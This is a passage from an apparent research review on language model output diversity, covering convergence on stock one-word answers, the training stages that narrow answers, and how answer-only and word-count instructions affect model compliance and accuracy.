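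The researchers also tested the base versions of three models. The table shows the average change in comprehensiveness for all eight restrictions and for the ban on "the" alone.

| Model | All restrictions, tuned | All restrictions, base | No "the", tuned | No "the", base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −26% | −8% | −24% | −23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −48% | +7% | −51% | +5% |
| Mistral-7B | −17% | −11% | −20% | −24% |

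Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning causes the problem and that base models show no systematic loss. Their results clearly support this for Qwen, but the evidence is weaker for the other two, because banning "the" hurt their base models about as much as their tuned ones. The base models also started from lower scores, around 6 out of 10 compared with 8 or 9, so their scores had less room to fall. A base model's performance depends heavily on its prompt, so a better prompt could change the comparison.

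Under one restriction, which only required the model to skip openers such as "Certainly!" and begin with the first sentence of substance, Qwen's average reply fell from 448 words to 113. The researchers suggest that the opener triggers a detailed reply, so removing it leads the model to respond differently. Another possible explanation is that the model had learned to associate such instructions with users who want brief answers.

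Without a restriction, Llama tended to open with a title in bold, such as "Gradient Descent: A Simple Explanation". With one, it began in plain prose, with "Gradient descent is a way to find". In a test on five prompts, the next-token probabilities with and without the restriction differed considerably within the first three tokens, and the difference grew after that.

The models could write longer replies that obeyed the restrictions if they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or "the". Llama kept 96% of the original length this way, compared with 49% when it had to obey the restriction from the start, and Qwen kept 59% instead of 13%. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the original request did not, so the extra step may not explain the whole gain. Adding that instruction to the original request would show how much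 of the loss in length a model can avoid without a first draft.

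## Why open requests draw generic replies, and which words models choose

A tuned model's reply to "Name a tree." can be generic in form and in content. In "Sure! One example is the oak. Would you like some more?", the form is generic because the opening and the offer would fit almost any request. Hedges such as "there are many possible answers" are also generic form. The content is generic because nearly every other model would also have produced "oak".

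A tuned model can use more varied wording than its base version and still tell more similar stories. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, models wrote stories from short prompts. A score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base version of Olmo 3 to 0.80 in the tuned reasoning version, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

It is hard to tell whether long replies to the same prompt share ideas, because their common topic, vocabulary and often layout make them look alike even when their ideas differ. Researchers often measure similarity by converting each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the lists. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) used this method to argue that models converge on the same ideas, with a similarity of 0.8 as its main threshold for convergence. *How Strong Is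 the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) compared replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also passed the threshold. Some of the convergence was probably real, since the pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often.

### Replies that suit many questions

Generic replies were already a problem in the chat programs of the 2010s. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. For the question "what is your name?", the model ranked "I don't know." first, with an average log probability of −0.91 per word. "Oh, my god!" scored −0.97, and "My name is Robert." scored lower, at −1.55.

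One reason is that "I don't know" is common. It appeared in 0.45% of the sentences in the training data and can follow almost any question. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) adds that dull replies are much alike, whereas informative ones differ from each other. Suppose that 10% of people asked their name say "I don't know" and the other 90% give their names, but no single name exceeds 2%. A program that picks the most likely reply will choose "I don't know".

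Li and colleagues changed the rule for choosing a reply. For a message S, their program looked for the reply T with the highest value of

log p(T given S) − λ log p(T)

The second term penalises replies that are likely whatever the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 1% after the question and 0.5% in general, while "My name is Robert" has 0.1% and 0.001%. The question makes the first reply twice as likely and the second 100 times as likely, so with λ at 1 the program gives the name. Holtzman and colleagues later used a similar idea to correct for competing wordings.

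On the subtitle data, the proportion of distinct two-word sequences rose almost fivefold, and the replies matched human ones better. But the penalty also applied to ordinary fluent language, which made some replies ungrammatical, so Li and colleagues limited it to the first few words of each reply.

This account fits the stock openings and hedges of current models, which suit many requests, but it does not explain the answer "oak", which suits very few. It is also about programs that search for the single most likely reply. If a model had learned that a third of people say "oak", sampling at temperature 1 would produce it a third of the time.

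### The One-Word Census

Parikh's survey asked models for single words, which removes form from the comparison, and counted the words they chose. Between July and early October 2026, Parikh sent 96 requests to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times each. Ninety-five of the requests named a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other was "Pick a word." Each request started a new conversation with no other instructions, at a requested temperature of 1. Parikh compared the 78,348 usable answers by exact match, without embeddings or a judge.

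| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Name a flower | rose | 92% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. "Pick a word" allows any word, yet 372 of the 816 answers were "serendipity". The next most common was "apple", with 44.

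Models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same alternative. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and "Tesla" 95% of the inventors other than Edison. Asking for something unusual also shifted most answers to the same few alternatives. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" drew 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request, but durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

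"Oak" is a correct answer to a request for a tree, and the request did not ask for variety. But tuned models also fail to vary their answers when a prompt calls for an even choice among options. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, more than 94% of the replies to such prompts named the same option.

Models from major developers agreed with each other more than the rest did, so small or weak models don't explain the agreement. Parikh split the panel into 87 models from the major American, Chinese and enterprise developers and 18 others, mostly small open models and models tuned to have a particular persona. The most common answer had an average share of 64% in the first group and 56% in the second. The major developers' models answered "serendipity" 49% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

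### How surprising is an answer?

To compare models, Parikh calculates the answer-choice surprisal of each answer, which measures how unlikely it is judged by the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂ [(number of times other models gave the answer + 1) ÷ (number of answers from other models + number of distinct answers)]

The distinct answers include those of the model being scored. Adding one to each count keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer. Surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely.

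Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree.", eight of them distinct, with 790 answers of "oak" and 20 of "maple". These figures are invented, but the share for "oak" matches the survey.

| Answer | Calculation | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| oak | −log₂ (791 ÷ 840) | 0.09 bits |
| maple | −log₂ (21 ÷ 840) | 5.3 bits |
| elm, which no other model gave | −log₂ (1 ÷ 840) | 9.7 bits |

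A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. A model that answered "oak" eight times would score 0.09 bits for this category, and one that answered "oak" seven times and "elm" once would score 1.3 bits. A high score can therefore come from a usual answer that differs from other models' usual answers, or from an occasional rare answer.

The overall scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Thirty-two percent of Phi-4's answers were unique to that model. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were real members of the category, such as pectolite for a mineral, so Phi-4's unusual answers were often valid. Persona-tuned models averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading American developers.

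The ranking depends very little on which models are in the comparison. When Parikh scored each model without its own relatives in the reference group, the ranking correlated at 0.993 with the original. Newer models are not consistently more conventional. Scores fell over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen but rose for several recent Claude models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98 bits. After Parikh separated small models from large ones, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

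### Unusual preferences and wide sampling

Parikh repeated the survey at a requested temperature of 0, where a model should give only its most probable answer. The score of WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest in the re-run. Its most probable answers were highly conventional, and its original score came from sampling less probable words. Phi-4's score fell by 1.98 bits but remained the highest at 3.32, so some of its most probable answers are unusual.

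The re-run cannot separate these causes for the 47 models whose answers varied as much as before, including every Claude model. For these models, Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.81 bits on this measure and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.08, close to their original scores of 1.76 and 1.19. Fable's answers are therefore different by default. For example, it named mango as a fruit in all eight runs.

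Written reasoning makes the final word more conventional. Among the 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with the default. The survey does not show why, but a model that considers several candidates before it answers may settle on the most typical one.

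*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that suppressing the reasoning of Olmo 3's Think models did not make their answers more varied. This does not necessarily contradict Parikh's result, because the paper measured variety among one model's own replies, while Parikh measured agreement with other models. A model that switched from always answering "oak" to always answering "birch" could become less conventional without becoming more varied. The results may also differ because the Think models had trained on written reasoning throughout, so an empty reasoning block was an unfamiliar input.

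### Models and people

Some agreement is natural, since people also favour certain examples. Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with the first answers American undergraduates gave when they listed category members in earlier studies, around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories, with an average share of 69% for their most common answer, against 36% for the students'.

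| Category | Answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation | doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

Models rarely gave some of the answers that people often give second. The tomato figure is ambiguous because a tomato is botanically a fruit, but the orange figure doesn't have this problem. Country was the clearest exception to the general pattern. Most students named their own country, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

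Each student contributed one first answer and each model contributed eight, so Parikh also gave every model a single vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer had 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The spread of votes was equivalent to about 2.2 equally popular answers among models and 8.9 among students.

The students were listing as many examples as they could, not giving one word. They were also a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. Small differences in wording can also change the answers a great deal. The models said "diamond" 30% of the time when asked for "a gemstone" and 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone". Parikh therefore repeated six categories on 44 of the models, using the exact wording of the human studies.

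### Why word frequency does not explain the choice

Although models learn from text, the answer they give most often is usually not the most common word in text. Parikh compared models' answers with a large database of word frequencies. The top answer in a category was also the most common word in the database, among the words models gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in ordinary text, but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

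Word frequency has some influence. Within a category, models tended to choose more common words more often, with an average correlation of 0.30. But if models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12%, not 63%.

A word's overall frequency in text is also weak evidence of how often it appears as an example of its category. "Potato" often appears in recipes, but that reveals little about how often people write it after "a vegetable, such as". Counting phrases like that would better test whether models' preference for certain words comes from ordinary text.

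### When the preference appears in training

Parikh also gave each of the 96 requests 20 times to three model families that have a published version for every stage of training, and scored the answers against the panel of 105 models. The table shows the average surprisal in bits and, in brackets, the share of answers that matched the panel's most common answer.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
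|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest change in all three models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it produced 92% of the total fall in surprisal. In Tülu, the later training stages moved the model slightly away from the panel.

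The base scores are hard to interpret, however, because a base model often fails to answer, and the word the scoring program records in those cases will probably look very surprising. Part of the fall in scores after fine-tuning therefore comes from the model learning to answer at all.

To get around this, Parikh compared probabilities directly. For each category, Parikh took about six of the panel's most common answers and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability after a plain question. The base models ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but the modal answer's share of the probability among the candidates rose from 44% to 58% after fine-tuning.

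So in most categories, the base model already preferred the same word as the panel. The test covers only words the panel often chose, so a base model might have preferred a word that was not on the list. The test also cannot show how much of the original 3.44-bit fall came from learning to answer.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion with metaphors. They had base models continue the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama-3.1-8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the same text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly compared it to a thief. Every reply had the same opening, so this test avoids the weakness of the word-substitution experiment by Yang and colleagues.

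Base models seem to have several favourite answers, and the prompt affects which one they give. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) studied this with random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, using 100 lead-ins that ranged from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to more formal phrases. A base model might favour 7 after one lead-in and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's preferences were almost the same whatever the lead-in, and they closely matched those that one of the lead-ins had produced in the base model. Preference training then put more probability on the numbers that were already favoured.

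That is good evidence for short lists of numbers. For more open requests, such as naming a color, Samanta and colleagues could not find a lead-in that gave the base model the same preferences as the tuned one, so the origin of those preferences is less certain.

### Can fine-tuning add a new favourite?

Fine-tuning strengthens a model's existing preferences more easily than it teaches new ones. Fortier and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,000 examples, one of which was a metaphor about time. When that metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, the model gave it much more often. When it compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and still said "river" 48% of the time. The model did learn an implausible metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

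"Serendipity" may be an example of this. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 answers to "Pick a word." After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these showed a model using an invented random-word tool, and "serendipity" was the word the tool returned most often.

Parikh treats this link as a correlation. "Serendipity" is about 30 times rarer in this data than the implausible metaphor was in the data from which Llama learned it, and Llama's training examples used exactly the same request as the test. Later training stages also reduced OLMo's share of "serendipity" answers to 2%, so OLMo's history does not explain why the panel as a whole gives that answer 46% of the time. Training a model with and without the "serendipity" examples would show whether they matter.

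*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a similar case from Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data.

### The case for blaming preference training

Other researchers think preference training is the main cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar text, and that training on their preferences pushes models towards it. Across 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

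The mathematics shows how a mild preference for familiar text could have a large effect. Let α be the strength of this preference, and β the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point during training. If several answers are equally good, the ideal result of training is to raise each answer's original probability to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

and then rescale. This is the same calculation as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. The next table applies it to the earlier example with three trees.

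| γ | oak | pine | elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference for familiar text) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

The calculation shows how a moderate favourite can become almost the only answer, assuming that training reaches the ideal result. It does not show that preference training narrows answers more than the stage before it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives another reason to suspect preference training, arguing that the penalty term itself gives too much weight to majority opinions.

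*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. Each version answered 200 factual questions ten times each, and a program grouped answers with similar wording. In the Zephyr family, the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after preference training. Liu concludes that preference training causes this collapse in variety.

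Those percentages correspond to 0, 3 and 8 questions out of 200. The average number of groups, which uses all the questions, suggests a more even split between SFT and preference training. It fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after preference training. In the Tülu family it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT and then rose to 9.31. Uncertainty about the next token, the basis of the branching factor, supports Liu's view better. It fell more than twice as much during preference training as during SFT.

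Grouping answers by wording can also separate answers that mean the same thing. In a larger test of one tuned model, Liu found that for 322 of 790 questions, the ten answers fell into several groups by wording but only one by meaning. A method that relies on wording could therefore miss some of the agreement in content that SFT produces.

The training data seems to matter as much as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same training stages with different data. The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two other models. It lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. The Instruct version learned from more sources and lost 38% and 23% in the same two stages. Its fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, so the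 38% may differ from the loss its data would cause in a base model. Still, both versions ended up with little more than a third of the original variety.

Tuning does not always make answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for some models and datasets, replies are more varied than the human texts they should resemble. In Parikh's survey, DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 categories and v3.2 did so in only 7.

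The best evidence suggests that SFT is the stage that most affects one-word answers, though much of the preference is already present in the base model. This evidence comes from only three open model families, and the developers of the most widely used models do not publish their intermediate versions.

### Removing the one-word instruction

The one-word instruction could have caused the agreement by ruling out longer names and explanations. Parikh therefore repeated the requests on all 105 models without "Reply with one word only" and recorded the first definite answer in each reply.

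| Answer | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| oak | 94% | 95% |
| rose | 93% | 85% |
| apple | 83% | 84% |
| blue | 81% | 77% |

Where the models strongly agreed on a word, they mostly still agreed when they could write freely. Names were the exception. In the earlier example of naming a painter, Picasso made up 59% of the answers with the instruction, but van Gogh was the most common answer without it.

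Models show similar agreement in longer writing. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, without limiting replies to one word, and had another model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, and in 85.1% of the 617 replies that gave only one metaphor. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so other topics would probably show less agreement.

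The ranking of models changed more than the common answers did. Parikh ranked the models by how distinctive they were with and without the one-word instruction, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.58. Rankings from two random halves of the one-word categories typically had a correlation of 0.87, so random variation in the one-word scores is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A model with unusual one-word answers may be fairly ordinary without the instruction.

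A one-word instruction therefore removes most of a reply's generic form but little of its generic content. An evaluator can use it to identify which tree language models usually name, as long as the category does not favour short names. It is much less reliable for identifying which model gives the most original answers in ordinary use.

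## Whether models obey a demand for a short answer

Models usually follow an instruction such as "Reply with one word only" when the request is easy. In Parikh's survey, 99.5% of answers were usable, although the scoring also accepted full sentences. Naming a tree requires no calculation, but when a question does, many models write out their steps despite an instruction not to, and those that obey often get the answer wrong.

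### What counts as an answer-only reply

An answer-only reply contains the answer and no other substantive text. Lei and colleagues also require the answer to be in a set form that the scoring program can find, which in this study was a box made with a typesetting command. They use T to mean all the readable text before the final answer.

Lei and colleagues illustrate the definition by sorting six replies to "42+79=?" into categories. All six replies give 121. The wordings in the table are examples of each category.

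| Reply | Illustrative wording | Category | Answer-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "121" | No other text | Yes |
| 2 | "40 + 70 = 110 and 2 + 9 = 11, so 121" | Explicit reasoning | No |
| 3 | "Sure! The answer is 121" | Generic or off-topic | No |
| 4 | A column addition explained line by line, then "121" | Explicit reasoning | No |
| 5 | A paragraph on the uses of arithmetic, then "121" | Generic or off-topic | No |
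| 6 | "Addition combines two numbers into a total. 121" | Relevant, but no reasoning | No |

Only the first reply passes. This strict rule suits an evaluator whose program compares the whole reply with "121", but a short stock phrase and a full worked solution count as the same failure. The measure also does not test correctness, so a bare "131" would pass, while a bare "121" outside the required box would fail. When the researchers checked 600 replies by hand, 35 had no text before the answer but failed because the program could not read the answer in the permitted form.

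Two other measures describe the extra text. The first is relevance, the similarity between the embeddings of the question and of T, which is 0 when T is empty. For a question about the share of GDP that the United States spent on its military in 2017, Qwen3-235B wrote "The correct answer is:" before its choice, and this text scored 0.31. DeepSeek-V4-Flash first stated that spending was around 3% to 3.5%, which scored 0.90.

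The second is the explicit inference rate, the share of replies in which T contains a step of reasoning, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judged this from only the question and T, with the final answer and the model's name hidden. Five people who judged the same 600 replies agreed with it 98.8% of the time on average. That figure includes 198 replies with no text to judge, but agreement on the other 402 was about 98%.

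### Six ways to control the reply

Lei and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 (4B, 32B and 235B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They used two benchmarks for each of three kinds of answer: yes or no (BoolQ and StrategyQA), multiple choice (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro), and answers to mathematics problems with no options (GSM8K and MATH). Every prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and the six settings differed as follows.

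| Setting | Reasoning mode | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | On | None |
| Thinking off | Off | None |
| Step by step | Off | "Think step by step." |
| Soft | Off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." |
| Strict | Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefill | Off | The reply already starts with "The answer is" and an open box |

Only the soft and strict settings test whether a model obeys a demand for a bare answer. The "thinking off" setting includes no such demand, so a model that shows its working there is responding as it usually does.

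Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so the researchers used its minimal setting. None of its replies counted as answer-only under that setting, even with the strict instruction, probably because the scoring rule also fails any reply where the service indicates hidden reasoning, whatever the visible text. The researchers therefore left Gemini out of the compliance averages.

### Compliance by answer space

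With thinking off, most models gave the answer and nothing else on 80% to 100% of the yes-or-no questions. The rate ranged from almost zero to 95% on multiple choice and was close to zero for every model on open mathematics. The next table shows how the strict instruction changed the rates for the three Qwen models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 98% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 98% → 100% |
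| StrategyQA | 92% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 69% → 100% |
| MMLU | 52% → 97% | 79% → 99% | 32% → 90% |
| MMLU-Pro | 34% → 88% | 38% → 99% | 17% → 54% |
| GSM8K | 0% → 0% | 0% → 93% | 0% → 0.5% |
| MATH | 0% → 2% | 0% → 27% | 0% → 1% |

Larger models do not necessarily obey more often. Qwen3-32B followed the strict instruction on 93% of GSM8K problems, while the 235B model almost never did. Few of the five models with a full off switch were close to the 40% average given earlier for open mathematics, and GPT-5.4 obeyed almost every time.

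The explicit inference rate shows the same pattern. With thinking off, models reasoned visibly in 5% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of replies to open mathematics questions. With the strict instruction, the rates were 0.1%, 5% and 62%. About three-quarters of these replies came from the two smaller Qwen models, so the percentages mostly reflect those two models.

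Even when prompted to think step by step, GPT-5.4 gave only the final answer to most yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

### The same question in three forms

GSM8K and MATH differ from BoolQ in subject as well as in answer space, so the low compliance on mathematics might simply reflect harder questions. To check this, Lei and colleagues took questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and rewrote each as a yes-or-no question and as an open question. One of the questions asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. In the original, the model chooses from 2500, 2, 50 and 25. In the yes-or-no version, it judges whether 50 is correct, and in the open version it is given no candidates.

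With thinking off, Qwen3-32B replied with only the answer on 62.5% of the yes-or-no versions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open ones. All three versions posed the same problems, so the difficulty of the subject cannot be the only cause of these differences. The rates for Qwen3-4B followed the same order but differed much less, at 12%, 4% and 0%.

The three versions are still not equally hard, because a model can sometimes reject a proposed answer for being too large or having the wrong sign, without solving the problem. The experiment therefore shows that the form of the question affects compliance, but not whether this is because the model sees a proposed answer or because it has less work to do.

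Whether a model obeys also depends on the subject. On the original multiple-choice questions in MMLU, with thinking off, Qwen3-32B replied with just the answer on 95.5% of humanities questions and 36.4% of science and mathematics questions, although it was more accurate in science and mathematics.

### How the wording of the instruction affects compliance

All the strict prompts in that study used the same sentence. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different sentence with the same meaning would work as well. Their evaluation suite, WISE, has 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered every version of a task three times, and a program counted all the words in the reply, including any heading or introduction.

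The next table shows the average compliance of 11 models with six versions of the instruction, where N is the required number of words.

| Instruction | Replies with the right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
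| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

Replies to the last version also missed the target by more, an average of three words compared with 0.7 for the plain instruction. In a second round with more phrasings, "Use no word count except N" did worst, at 18.7%.

The double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain instruction, so negative wording alone does not explain these differences. Zhan and colleagues also tried two longer positive sentences on nine of the models. The plain instruction scored 54.9%, compared with 48.2% for "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" and 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". The sentences differ in both length and where the number appears, so the test does not isolate the cause of the lower scores.

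Misunderstanding is not a good explanation either, judging by how people read the instructions. All five annotators took "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to mean exactly N words, but models complied with it 12 percentage points less often than with the plain version.

The wording of the instruction can change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Between those two wordings, 24% of model pairs swapped order, not counting ties. A test with only one wording therefore partly measures how well each model responds to that wording.

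The evidence for one-word requests is indirect because the shortest target in WISE was five words. To write exactly five words, a model has to plan a phrase that ends in the right place, whereas for a one-word answer it only has to start with the answer and stop. Easier requirements seem less sensitive to wording. When any length from 8 to 12 words was allowed, compliance among six models fell only from 89% with a positive instruction to 81% with an "avoid" version.

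Another test suggests that wording can still affect compliance with a requirement about a single word. When the same six models had to include a given keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77% with the positive wording to 44% with the "avoid" version. Running WISE with N set to one would test one-word answers directly. Until someone does, a short positive instruction is the safer choice for controlling length, though not for every format. When models had to reply in valid JSON with nothing around it, the "avoid" wording did best, at 21% compared with 13%.

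### What obedience costs

The average loss of 15 percentage points on open mathematics includes both models that obeyed the strict instruction and models that ignored it. The table separates the two groups and shows how each model's accuracy changed compared with thinking off.

| Model | Answer-only, GSM8K | Change in accuracy, GSM8K | Answer-only, MATH | Change in accuracy, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
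| Qwen3-4B | 0% | +0.1 | 2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | −49.0 | 27% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | −25.1 | 61% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

The two models that kept writing out their working scored almost as well as before. The other three lost about 25 points on average across the two benchmarks, which is a better estimate of how much obeying the instruction lowers scores. A ranking based on these scores would favour the models that ignored the instruction. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the study, scored 90% on GSM8K under the strict instruction, while Qwen3-32B scored 44%.

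Gemini's accuracy rose by 11 points on GSM8K and 22 on MMLU-Pro under the strict instruction. Some of the increase may come from formatting, since a shorter reply may have made it easier to format the boxed answer correctly. Across the first five settings, only 87% of Gemini's replies contained a readable boxed answer, compared with over 99% for DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen model.

The results under the soft instruction show that accuracy falls because the steps are missing, not because the reply contains only the answer. This instruction allowed a short lead-in but no explanation, and words like "The answer is" do not help solve a problem. None of Qwen3-32B's replies to mathematics problems under this instruction were answer-only, yet its accuracy fell from 93% to 52% on GSM8K and from 72% to 37% on MATH.

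On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was around 85% both with thinking off and with the strict instruction. Most models already gave bare answers with thinking off, so the strict instruction had little reasoning left to remove. Thinking did help Qwen3-32B on StrategyQA, whose questions often require combining several facts. The model scored 81.5% with thinking on and 72.1% with the strict instruction. On BoolQ, where the answer is in a supplied passage, its scores were 89.2% and 89.7%.

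### Why some questions need written steps

A model does a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token. Writing out steps lets it do more calculation before it answers and puts intermediate results into the text, where it can use them. Suppose a baker makes 14 trays of 12 rolls, sells 96 rolls and packs the rest in bags of six. A model that writes "14 × 12 = 168" and "168 − 96 = 72" only has to divide 72 by 6 to find the number of bags. If it must start with the answer, it has to work out all three steps before its first token. Naming the capital of France only requires recalling a fact, so writing more first would add little.

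The results for individual MMLU subjects fit this explanation. The table shows Qwen3-32B's results on six of them. With the strict instruction, the model gave only the answer to every question in all six subjects.

| Subject | Answer-only, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Professional psychology | 97% | 83% | 83% |
| US history (high school) | 97% | 95% | 94% |
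| College physics | 11% | 93% | 74% |
| Formal logic | 8% | 86% | 66% |
| Abstract algebra | 0% | 92% | 72% |

In these subjects, the model usually wrote out its working when it needed to and skipped it when it did not. On a set of questions about moral scenarios, however, it always gave bare answers with thinking off and scored 59%, compared with 73% with thinking on.

The rewritten questions provide another test, because all of them require a numerical answer. If the set of possible answers determined how much harm the strict instruction does, that harm should be small on the yes-or-no versions.

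| Form | Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Qwen3-4B, strict | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 81% | 60% | 79% | 70% |
| Multiple choice | 72% | 54% | 78% | 53% |
| Open | 50% | 49% | 53% | 40% |

Both models lost accuracy on the yes-or-no versions, and Qwen3-4B fell to 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its score on the open versions barely changed, but it mostly did not follow the instruction there, giving the answer alone in 13% of its replies. Whether a model can answer a question accurately in one word therefore depends more on how much it has to work out first than on whether the answer is one word long.

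Short replies can also miss a detail in the question. One MATH problem asked for the smallest value that met a condition. Qwen3-4B gave the correct answer, −9, after 61 words of working, but gave 9 when it had to answer directly. Such errors add to what researchers call the format tax, the accuracy lost when a reply must follow a format.

### Forcing the answer with a prefill

If a model does not follow the instruction, an evaluator can start the reply for it. Lei and colleagues began each reply with "The answer is" and an open box, so the next token had to go inside the box. They did this with the three Qwen models and DeepSeek, but not with GPT-5.4 or Gemini, because they could not confirm that those services let a model continue a reply an evaluator had started. The table compares average accuracy for the four models tested this way.

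| Answer space | Thinking off | Strict instruction | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 84% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 78% | 73% | 60% |
| Open mathematics | 84% | 72% | 33% |

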